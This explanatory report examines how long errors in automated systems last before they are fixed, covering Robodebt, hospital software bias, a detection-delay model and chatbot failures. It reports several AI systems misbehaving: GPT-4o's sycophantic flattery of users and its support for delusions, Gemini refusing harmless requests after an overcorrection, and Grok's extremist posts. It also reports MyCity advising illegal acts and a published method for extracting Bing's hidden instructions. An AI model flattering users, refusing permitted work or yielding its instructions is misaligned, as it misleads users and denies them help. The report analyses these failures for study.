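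People who challenged a Robodebt debt could win without changing anything for anyone else. An Australian who appealed to the first level of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal got a private hearing and an unpublished decision. Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of that tribunal, counted 220 such decisions against Robodebt. Writing for the University of Sydney (2023), he argues that the government never appealed any of them because an appeal would have made the rulings public. The Royal Commission found that the department followed the tribunal's directions in each case but otherwise ignored what it had said about averaging. When a woman brought the first of the two Federal Court cases, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. Each correction helped the person who received it but removed the complaint most likely to stop the scheme.

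Staff complaints had a similar result. Taylor understood the problem but had no power to stop the letters. Her superiors did, but the government had announced that the wider package, which consisted mostly of this scheme, would save A$1.7 billion over five years, and admitting the error meant giving up the savings. In Michigan, one critic eventually gained such power. According to Bridge Michigan, Steve Gray, a claimants' advocate who had exposed the flaws in MiDAS, became head of the unemployment agency in 2019, long after the computer had stopped making decisions alone.

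In Robodebt, almost all of the delay was attribution delay. If the legal advice of 2014 was enough evidence, the government took nearly five years to accept it. That starting point may be too early, because the advice said only that averaging "might" be inconsistent with the law, and the Ombudsman later seemed to settle the question. Even counting from January 2017, when newspapers were widely reporting the wrong debts, the delay was two years and eight months. The government ended the practice about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice in 2019, and it could have asked the Solicitor-General the same question in 2014.

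The stages are harder to separate for MiDAS. The agency stopped letting the computer make the decisions 16 months before the state published an error rate, so someone there must already have recognised at least part of the problem. But with a ten-day deadline for replies, the first false accusations probably reached people within weeks of the system's launch, and it ran unsupervised for 22 months. The agency had the results of appeals during that time, so it had less excuse for waiting than drug regulators, who in many cases had only a few reports of a reaction with several possible causes.

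### A bias that no patient could see

Some automated errors don't produce complaints. Many American hospitals use commercial software to decide which patients with complicated illnesses should get extra help, such as more nursing time. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically considered those in the top 3% for this extra help.

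Patients with a lower score received no letter. They generally didn't know that the score existed, and their doctors couldn't tell from a single patient that it was unfair. The researchers had both the scores and the medical records, so they could detect the unfairness by comparing the health of patients with equal scores. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

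The software did not use race as an input. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had worse access to care. The software therefore tended to underestimate how sick Black patients were. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a developer who checked only those predictions would have found nothing wrong.

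The researchers estimated that without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of the automatically selected group instead of 17.7%. They reported the problem to the manufacturer, which confirmed it in its own data on 3.7 million patients and worked with them on a fix. A new score that predicted health as well as cost reduced the bias by 84%, measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score. This was a test on existing records, so it doesn't show that every hospital adopted the new score or that anyone traced the patients who had missed out.

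The delay here came mostly from missing evidence. Nearly four years passed between the end of the data in 2015 and publication in October 2019, but the manufacturer apparently accepted the result without a long dispute once it saw the comparison. It could also fix the product without giving up the product's purpose, whereas Robodebt would have lost much of its promised savings without averaging.

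### Were these errors well-meant?

The health software is the clearest case of a well-meant error, since its purpose was to get more help to the sickest patients. Robodebt doesn't fit the definition, because it was meant to recover money from the people it harmed, and some officials deceived others to protect it. Even so, the judge in 2021 thought a massive "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, but cleared four others of corrupt conduct. Other officials may simply have failed to look. Wong (2024), in *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music*, reports that a separate inquiry found that 12 officials had breached the public service code and described them as blinded to the risks.

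MiDAS falls somewhere between a well-meant mistake and deliberate harm. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim, and much of what went wrong looks like carelessness, but Gray believed the system's effect of keeping people off benefits was intentional.

The years of denial over Robodebt are therefore a poor guide to how long an honest AI company would take to accept a mistake. Such a company has another advantage if its users can switch to a competitor, which people on benefits can't do. But this doesn't apply when an employer, insurer or government buys an AI system and uses it on other people, because those people can complain without the developer losing a customer.

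Even a company that wants to know about its errors can lose the information as the tribunal did. If its support staff give each unhappy user a corrected answer or a refund and close the ticket, nobody may notice that a thousand tickets describe the same fault. Somebody has to compare the complaints and be able to get the system changed.

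## How do scale and delay determine the harm done before a fix?

A thousand complaints about one fault are better evidence than ten, and a widely used system produces a thousand much sooner. It also harms more people on each day that the company spends working out what to do. The simple model below can show which effect is larger. It is new, but its parts are standard, and it has a precedent in how Google engineers rank risks to an online service. Brown's *Know thy enemy* explains that they add the average time to detect a failure to the average time to repair it, then multiply the total by the number of such failures they expect in a year and by the share of users affected. That works well for outages, which anyone can see. But the time to detect an error like the missing dose limit depends on how many people use the system, so the model has to treat detection time separately.

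### A formula for the harm

Suppose a system makes V decisions a day, and a share p of them would end in harm even if it worked as intended, since some children fall ill whatever their parents read. A faulty update raises this share to p + d. The excess, d, is the harm due to the error. Someone who counts harmful outcomes sees only the total and has to judge whether it is higher than chance would explain. The usual sample-size calculation gives the number of decisions this takes:

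n ≈ 8.6 p(1 − p) / d²

The formula assumes a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong and catches a real error of size d 90% of the time. The term p(1 − p) measures how much single outcomes vary by chance. The 8.6 is the square of 1.645 + 1.282, the points on the bell curve for those two percentages. Because d is squared, an error half as large takes four times as many decisions to detect.

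Gathering the evidence takes n/V days. The remaining delays don't depend directly on V. They are the latency before harm becomes visible, the attribution delay and the correction delay, and F is their sum in days. The error causes dV excess harms a day for n/V + F days, so:

total excess harm = d(n + VF)

If p is 1% and d is 0.1 percentage points, harmful outcomes rise from 10 to 11 in 1,000, and n is about 85,000.

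| | 100 decisions a day | 10 million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time to gather the evidence | 2.3 years | 12 minutes |
| Excess harms in that time | 85 | 85 |
| Further excess harms if F is 3 days | 0.3 | 30,000 |
| Further excess harms if F is a year | 37 | 3.65 million |

The second row is the same for both systems because this part of the harm depends on how many decisions the evidence requires, however long they take. The rest grows in proportion to V. When F is three days, the two parts are equal at about 28,000 decisions a day. Above that volume, more of the harm happens during the other delays than while evidence is still coming in.

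Hospital systems can be well below this level. *Validation is not enough* followed four AI systems in clinical use for 18 to 24 months. Each produced between 68,000 and 1.24 million outputs in that time. The least used system handled roughly 100 cases a day and would not have reached 85,000 by the end of the study, while the busiest would have reached that number in about six weeks.

Consumer chatbots are far above it. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. The figure is the company's own, but Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analysed conversations shared by US volunteers, found that health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten. If a quarter of those 40 million people act on an answer, that is 10 million decisions a day.

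Scale therefore removes most of the statistical delay but multiplies the harm done during every other delay. In the invented dosing case, gathering evidence took 28 of the 66 days, and other delays took the remaining 38. With ten times as many parents, the evidence might have come in within three days. The episode would then have lasted about 41 days instead of 66, but about six times as many parents would have read the faulty answer.

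Even a company that automates everything cannot reduce F to zero. Sachto (2022) points out in *Are your SLOs realistic?* that if the logs that feed an alarm take five minutes to load, every alarm comes five minutes late. An automatic switch to a backup also takes time to take effect. In the large system, a five-minute delay adds about 35 excess harms.

Under this formula, large systems also have the advantage that even their very small errors can be detected in practice. The harm done while evidence accumulates is dn, or 8.6 p(1 − p)/d, which grows as the error gets smaller. An excess of 0.01 points would cause about 850 harms before counting could detect it, ten times as many as the larger error. The large system would reach that point in less than a day, but the small system would need more than 230 years, so in practice nobody would ever detect its error by counting.

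A safer system can still do more harm in total if more people use it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares changes in harm with changes in exposure for this reason. In its case study of conversational AI and self-harm, estimated harm rose but use rose much faster, which suggests the systems became safer per use. If a company halves d while V grows tenfold, each day of delay causes five times as much harm as before under the formula.

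### Harms too rare to appear in a test

When a harm is rare, there may be no cases to count. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule for surgeons who report no complications. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, its true risk could still be as high as 3/n (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval). This "rule of three" works because, if the risk is r, the chance of seeing no case among n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3.

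By the same rule, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires 3/r decisions, or three million for a harm that occurs once in a million decisions. The small system would take 82 years to make that many, and the large one about seven hours.

The Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine shows how quickly wide use can expose a rare harm. The FDA authorised it on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, 45 days later, the FDA and the CDC, the US public health agency, recommended a pause. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) reported six cases of an unusual blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses. At that rate, a trial would have needed about 3.4 million participants for a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

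Six cases were enough partly because this kind of clot, combined with a low platelet count, is so rare that almost none would be expected by chance. Symptoms also appeared only 6 to 13 days after vaccination. Six extra headaches would not have revealed a problem. Waiting would also have put patients at risk, because doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous in these cases. The pause gave the agencies time to warn doctors.

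AI developers have the same problem with tests before release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. At 10 million decisions a day, that rate would produce 30,000 failures.

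The rule gives only an upper bound, so the true rate may be much lower or zero. It also assumes that the test would have caught the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking, when a study reports no adverse events, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. In the dosing case, a test that checked only whether the stated dose was right could have passed a million answers without detecting the missing limit.

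### When the count misleads

The formula assumes that somebody observes every outcome. This is seldom true, since doctors and patients may report fewer than a tenth of adverse reactions. If only one harm in ten is counted, n rises about tenfold. The small system then needs more than 23 years and the large one about two hours, by which time each has caused around 850 excess harms.

Outcomes can also take time to become known. In the four hospital systems, results in acute care were usually known within hours or days, but those for diagnosis and imaging took weeks. These weeks are part of F, so having more patients does not shorten them. Searching social media for complaints has a similar limit. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) automatically sorts public posts about AI harms and can detect a new problem as soon as people write about it, but acknowledges that the delay still depends on when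 the people affected choose to post.

Some AI tools change the outcome that would show whether they were right. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. If the drugs work, the patients stay healthy and the prediction looks wrong. The better the tool is at preventing illness, the more this effect distorts its measured accuracy. Hospitals could withhold the predictions for a random group of patients as a comparison, but once doctors rely on the tool, withholding them may put those patients at risk.

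Another assumption is that each decision adds independent information. If every parent asks ten questions and the answers are either all harmful or all harmless, the ten decisions count as only one observation, and n again rises tenfold. The large system makes enough decisions to reach the higher n easily. Errors shared by many copies of a model raise further problems, which belong under the topic of how mistakes spread between systems.

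A wrong baseline is more serious because extra data don't correct it. The formula treats p as known, but if complaints rise by 0.1 points for an unrelated reason, such as a bad flu season, the result looks exactly like the error in the example. A larger count then only makes the false conclusion more certain. An equal fall in complaints can hide a real error completely.

This happened when researchers tested whether the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US system that monitors the records of several health insurers, could detect a known harm. An older whooping cough vaccine carried a higher risk of seizures than a newer one, but *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the older vaccine appeared safer in the test. Recorded seizure rates had changed strongly over the years, most likely because the insurers had become better at collecting data, and this trend distorted the comparison.

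The 12 minutes in the table are optimistic even for a system with perfect records, because people who use a chatbot at dawn differ from those who use it in the afternoon. In the Rutgers University data, health makes up about one in eight ChatGPT conversations around five and six in the morning, compared with one in ten overall. A company that compared 12 minutes of early-morning traffic with an all-day average could easily see a difference of 0.1 points that was not caused by an update.

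Comparing two versions over the same period avoids much of this problem, which is one reason for a staged release. It needs more data, about 170,000 decisions in each of two equal groups, because chance now affects both. Drug-safety researchers also use negative controls, which are outcomes the product could not have caused. If these seem to rise too, something is wrong with the comparison. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* uses negative controls to estimate systematic error in the data, and corrects separately for false alarms from testing the same data repeatedly.

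Repeated testing matters because the formula assumes a single check of the data, after exactly n decisions. Nobody knows in advance when an error will begin, so a company has to keep checking, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which is about detecting when a language model starts to make things up, restates a classical limit on how fast any such monitoring can be. The expected delay is at least ln γ / D observations, where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount of evidence each observation supplies.

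In the example, D is only about 0.00005. If the company accepts one false alarm a year from the large system, γ is 3.65 billion, and the limit comes to about 450,000 decisions. That is five times the original n, but the system makes that many decisions in 65 minutes. (The limit is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, so this is a rough figure.)

Repeated testing has also worked on real medical records. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test using the records of about eight million insured people over six years. The test found the known harms of four out of five drugs, including rofecoxib, and raised no alarm for two drugs used as negative controls. The researchers already knew which harms to look for, which made the task easier than finding unknown harms.

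Most of these complications multiply n by five or ten, which stretches the small system's 2.3 years to decades but adds only an hour or two for the large one. But no amount of traffic makes up for late outcomes or wrong baselines.

### Errors that grow while nobody corrects them

Some errors grow, rather than doing the same amount of harm every day, because people or later steps build on them. For example, an AI agent may enter a wrong figure in a company's records, and other agents may copy it into new ones. If such an error doubles every two days, it will be 32 times its original size after a delay of ten days, but about 5.7 times after five.

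Suppose the 0.1-point excess in the large system doubles in this way. It starts at 10,000 excess harms a day and causes about 890,000 over ten days, compared with 100,000 if it had stayed constant. If the company halves the delay to five days, the total falls by 85%, to about 130,000, whereas the total for a constant error would fall by only 50%.

Growth can't continue at this rate for long. Ten days of doubling take the excess from 0.1 to 3.2 points, and another ten would take it above 100%, so the error must run out of new decisions to affect. A growing error is also easier to detect, because the number of decisions needed to detect it (n) falls with the square of the excess (d). At 3.2 points it would be detectable after about a hundred decisions, provided that people still recognise the copies as errors. If they use the copied records to check the original figure, the error may look more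 trustworthy as it spreads.

### Correcting too hard on old information

Delay can also turn a correction into a new error. Suppose that after the dosing case the company wants its assistant to give more warnings about medicines. It adjusts the assistant a little every day, guided by user reports that are T days old. If x(t) is the gap between the right level of warnings and the actual level on day t, and the company closes a share k of the reported gap each day, then:

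x′(t) = −k x(t − T)

The left side is the rate at which the gap changes. The right side contains the gap as it was T days ago, so the company keeps adding warnings for T days after the assistant already has enough. What happens next depends only on the product kT (Haskovec, 2020, *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*).

| kT | What happens to the gap | Share closed per day if reports are 10 days old |
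|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/e (about 0.37) | It closes smoothly | Up to 3.7% |
| Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57) | It swings between too few and too many warnings, less each time | 3.7% to 15.7% |
| Above π/2 | The swings keep growing | More than 15.7% |

(At exactly π/2 the swings can continue at a constant size.)

The upper threshold comes from trying a solution of the form e^(λt), which turns the equation into λ = −k e^(−λT). *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) works through this step. On the border between shrinking and growing swings, λ is purely imaginary and can be written iω. The real part of the equation then requires cos(ωT) = 0, and the imaginary part gives ω = k, so kT = π/2. A full swing takes 2π/ω, which is four times the delay, or 40 days when reports are ten days old.

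If a company closes 20% of the reported gap each day using ten-day-old reports, kT is 2 and its corrections overshoot, though it may think it is being careful. Suppose the assistant has been giving a steady 1 unit too few warnings. After ten days of corrections based on that figure, it gives 1 unit too many. The surplus keeps growing, to a peak of 1.5 units on day 15, because the company is still reacting to reports of a shortage. The company then removes warnings for too long, and by day 34 the assistant is about 2.1 units short, roughly twice the original shortage.

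At 3% a day there would be no swings, but the gap would take about two weeks to halve. If the gap is hurting people, this caution does more harm, since every extra day adds to F. Reports of varying age don't necessarily help either. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones, the condition for a smooth return that Haskovec cites becomes stricter, and k times the average delay must be at most 0.25. Larger swings would still die out in that case.

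A real company need not behave like this equation, because engineers who know their reports are ten days old can make one change and wait to see its effect before making another. A rollback avoids the problem almost entirely, because the company already knows how the old version behaved and doesn't have to guess how large a correction to make. The risk of overshooting is greatest when no good earlier version exists and the company is under public pressure to respond visibly every day. If reports were two days old instead of ten, the company could act faster and more safely, closing up to 18% of the gap each day without overshooting.

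## How fast were flawed chatbot releases caught and withdrawn?

Companies have usually acted within days when a new chatbot or an update has gone wrong in public. In seven well-known cases from 2016 to 2025, the median time from launch to the company's first action was about three days. For new drugs, Downing's team found a median of 4.2 years between approval and the first safety event. However, the seven chatbot faults were all easy to see, which makes them a poor sample of AI errors in general. One faulty chatbot, run by New York City, stayed online for 22 months after journalists showed that it told businesses to break the law.

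| Release | Launch | First public reports | First company action | Withdrawal or fix | Where the fault came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft) | 23 March 2016 | 24 March | Shutdown within about a day | Same shutdown | Hostile users |
| Galactica (Meta) | 15 November 2022 | Within three days | Demo taken offline on 17 November | Same; researchers could still get the models | Model invented facts |
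| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 7 February 2023 | 14 February | Limit on chat length, 17 February | No withdrawal; limit later loosened | Model lost track in long chats |
| Gemini's images of people (Google) | Early February 2024 | Soon after launch | Pause on 22 February | Same pause, with no date set for a return | The attempt to help |
| AI Overviews (Google) | Mid-May 2024 | Late May | Removal of single answers by hand | Over a dozen changes; glue advice persisted on 12 June | Jokes taken as advice; some hostile searches |
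| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | New instructions on 27 April | Rollback complete around 29 April | The attempt to help |
| Grok update (xAI) | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | Replies paused after 16 hours | Faulty instructions removed by 11 July | Old instructions; hostile users |

### What caused the faults

Two of the seven failures, Gemini's images and the GPT-4o update, came directly from attempts to serve users better. The failures of Galactica, Bing Chat and AI Overviews also count as well-meant errors because their makers meant to help, but they came from weaknesses in the model or in the material it drew on. Hostile users played a large part in the other two.

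Twitter users misused Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released to imitate how people aged 18 to 24 write on social media (Fortune, 2016). By the day after its release they had taught it to post racist and homophobic messages, and Microsoft shut it down, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016).

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that its update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had mistakenly restored old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok began to echo extremist posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been too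 compliant with users' prompts, but some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and tested which lines were responsible. By xAI's account, it switched off Grok's replies at about 3 pm, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after staff had noticed.

Microsoft launched its new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, as a preview on 7 February 2023. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists what reporters and bloggers published over the next ten days. On 10 February one article described how to make the bot reveal its hidden instructions, and reports of erratic and threatening answers followed from 14 February. In *The new Bing & Edge* (2023), a post about the first week, Microsoft said that the model could become confused about what it was answering in chats of 15 or more questions, and that it sometimes took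 on the user's tone. Microsoft then limited the length of chats but kept the product online.

Galactica was a language model for science, trained on data that included 48 million papers. Meta offered it for tasks such as summarising research, solving maths problems, and writing Wiki articles and scientific code. It produced fluent text that was often false, and users mocked it from its release on 15 November 2022, as Al-Sibai recounts in *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers*. The demo's operators paused it two days later and offered the models to researchers who wanted to study them, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

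Two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up. OpenAI admitted this at launch and kept ChatGPT online, and a year later it had 100 million weekly users, according to VentureBeat (2023). Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told the outlet that Galactica made things up less than other models, but that people had expected a finished product from a research demo. The speed of a withdrawal therefore depends partly on what users think they have been promised, and a fast withdrawal is little evidence of whether anyone can fix the fault.

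Some early AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places among its search results, recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza or advised people how many rocks to eat. Google's *AI Overviews* traces the glue advice to forum posts. Almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before, and one of the few web pages on the subject was a satirical article republished by a geology software company. Google had tested the feature on samples of typical searches and on a share of real traffic, but a sample of typical searches is unlikely to include such a rare question.

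Google also blamed nonsensical searches that seemed designed to cause errors, and many faked screenshots. Fakes make public complaints harder to rely on, because a company has to work out which ones are true before it can fix anything. At first Google removed bad answers by hand, as Pixel Envy's *Google's A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* notes. It then made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and on forum posts as sources. The glue advice was still appearing on 12 June, according to Roytburg's *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (2024).

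In its defence, Google said that AI Overviews had violated its content policies on fewer than one in seven million of the unique queries where they appeared. At that rate, a billion such queries would still produce up to about 140 violations. The figure also excludes answers that were wrong but broke no policy.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI prepared an update meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT praised virtually any idea users proposed and even supported delusions and destructive plans.

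OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Results generally looked good on the offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users, with further checks on questions about health and suicide. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

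Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the new version worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the version's good numbers than to these vague doubts.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Saturday and Sunday | Watched early use and feedback; by Sunday, recognised the problem |
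| Late Sunday night | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The detection delay was therefore about three days and the correction delay about two. The new instructions reduced the flattery while the rollback was under way. Although the previous version was ready, the rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

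The faulty update still probably reached well over 100 million people before the first fix. This estimate assumes that weekly users spread their visits evenly across the week, so that at least 70 million came each day. Most of the people reached may not have asked anything that invited flattery.

### Why users' ratings caused the fault and hid it

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a reply is correct, safe or helpful, and each has a weight. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

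Suppose a user shows the model a bad business plan. In this invented example, the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 0.6 and 0.95. If the ratings make up 10% of the total score, the honest reply wins by 0.78 to 0.55. If they make up 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.77 to 0.68. The order reverses at a weight of about 46%, and near that point a small change in the weight decides which reply the training encourages.

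OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. Memory also seemed to make the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. User ratings were therefore probably one cause among several. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

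The A/B test then measured almost the same things that training had rewarded: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two replies, and how much people used the model. A user who likes being told that his plan is brilliant will give that reply a thumbs-up in the test, just as he did in the training data. A larger test would not have helped, just as it would not correct a wrong baseline.

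Bing's ratings had been misleading in a similar way. When Microsoft admitted in a post that long chats went wrong, it also reported that 71% of users' feedback on the answers was positive. The ratings were high because most chats were too short to run into the fault, not because users liked it. An average over all answers therefore revealed little about the bad ones.

The flattery came to light, even though the people receiving it tended to like it, because many users complained and other people read published conversations. The model wasn't flattering these readers, so they could judge the business plan for themselves. A thumbs-up shows the company only that one person was pleased at that moment.

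The programmer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and the A/B test over its testers (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). OpenAI largely agrees, and has promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good. This is reasonable, but easier to say in hindsight. Testers may well feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI did not publish how often that happens. A specific test for sycophancy, which the company also promised, would give testers firmer evidence for their concerns.

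### What made a quick fix possible

Most of these faults were visible in a single exchange, and users needed no statistics or special knowledge to recognise an absurd image or a recipe with glue in it. Bing's odd behaviour mostly appeared in long conversations, which may be one reason reports of it came a week after launch. In the dosing case, only a parent who already knew the limit could notice that it was missing.

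Users could also publish what they saw. Tay and Grok posted their replies on a social network, where anyone could read them without waiting for a screenshot. These two were also stopped fastest, within about a day. The public replies may have sped up the response, but two cases are far too few to prove it, and the companies may also have acted faster because Nazi slogans are more urgent to stop than bad recipes.

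In each case one company could also change the product for everyone. Meta could close the public demo of Galactica, but it had no such control over models that researchers ran themselves. Meta initially gave its next family of models, Llama, only to people who filled in a form. Within a week someone had posted a link to the model files on the message board 4chan, and Meta could no longer recall them.

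The companies' responses depended most on whether they had an older version to return to. OpenAI could return to the previous GPT-4o, and xAI could delete the bad instructions. Google had no earlier version of AI Overviews that everyone trusted, so it left the feature on and fixed it piece by piece. A company with no older version and no quick fix could still switch the feature off, as Google did with Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Switching a feature off is easier when it is new and few people depend on it.

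### New York's MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to answer business owners' questions about city rules. On 29 March 2024, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* reported that the bot told bosses they could take workers' tips and landlords they could discriminate by source of income. The bot also said shops could refuse cash, which city law forbids.

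Four days later the mayor, Eric Adams, acknowledged problems and said his team would fix them. But the bot stayed online, as Offenhartz (2024) reports in *New York City's AI chatbot*. The city added a clearer warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The bot still told reporters who asked that they could use it for professional business advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). One of the mayor's advisers compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that also made mistakes and then improved.

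The city improved some of the bot's answers and in March 2025 extended it to general questions about city services, but it was still unreliable. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's* (2025) MyCity system found that the bot gave different answers to identical questions. For example, the bot first told the auditors that it had no information on business trash disposal, then answered the same question in detail.

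The city and its auditors also disagreed over what the users' ratings meant. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but left only 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The city preferred to count negative ratings as a share of all questions, around 2.25%, which treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors preferred the share of ratings that were negative, 71%, which may overstate dissatisfaction if unhappy users are more likely to respond. The city's claim of more than 95% accuracy was also doubtful, because its own data for August 2025 gave between 84.8% and 92.7% when recalculated per question asked.

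In January 2026 New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the outlet's reporting and suggested the cut. The city had taken the bot down by 4 February, and City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirms that it is gone.

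The MyCity chatbot met most of the conditions that made the other fixes quick. Someone who knew the law could see the errors in a single answer, journalists and readers published them, and the city controlled the only copy. The city had no better version to restore, but business owners would have lost little if it had switched the bot off during repairs, because the official web pages the bot drew on were still available. The city took about six months to recognise the errors and another 22 to remove the bot. In Robodebt, by contrast, the long delay came before officials accepted that the system was wrong.

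The city lacked a strong reason to act. The bot received only about 36 questions a day in the summer of 2025, so the city could not lose many users over it, and Adams had promised to make it the best chatbot system in the world. Officials may also have sincerely believed that it would soon improve. That hope is less reasonable when a chatbot tells an employer to keep the staff's tips than when it recommends the wrong restaurant.

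### Corrections that went too far

Gemini's faulty images came partly from an attempt to avoid an older fault, which was showing people of only one ethnic group. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explains that Google wanted a request for football players, for example, to produce a range of people. Its adjustments failed to exclude requests where a range made no sense, such as those about particular historical settings. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

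SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that users noticed problems with Gemini's images shortly after the launch, but wide criticism came only in the third week. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google then paused all images of people and explained itself the next day. The pause also blocked images that had been fine.

Google describes Gemini's problem as a correction that applied too widely. This differs from the overshooting that happens when a company keeps making corrections based on old reports. Google would not have learned where the correction should stop from newer reports of the original fault. It needed to test requests that the change was not supposed to affect.

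Bing's limits were also stricter than the known problem required. Microsoft had linked the trouble to chats of 15 or more questions, but its second *The new Bing & Edge* post announced a maximum of five turns per chat and 50 per day. Microsoft argued that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports that the company raised the limits to six and 60 after a backlash, and planned further increases. Starting low and loosening the limits in small steps annoyed people, but it gave Microsoft a chance to see whether the trouble came back.

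MyCity may have had a similar problem. After the first reports, the city appeared to restrict which questions the bot would answer. A year and a half later, a city review found that the bot had failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have been able to answer. A count of illegal answers alone would have missed these failures, though nobody has shown that the earlier restrictions caused them.

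OpenAI met the opposite complaint in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in ChatGPT and many users found its manner cold. Within days it restored GPT-4o for paying users, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer. It is hard to tell from the complaints whether GPT-5 was an overcorrection. Some users had probably benefited from GPT-4o's friendly tone, while others missed being flattered, and both groups would ask for the old model back. If OpenAI had simply followed their preferences, it would have relied on the same kind of signal that had misled it in April.

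### Conspicuous faults and an ignored complaint

A list of famous failures contains only faults conspicuous enough to become famous. It leaves out errors that no single user could recognise, like the bias in the hospital software, and the slower harms of flattery, which may continue after the most embarrassing answers have stopped. The median of three days therefore describes how fast companies reacted to public embarrassment and can't be used to estimate how long an ordinary error lasts.

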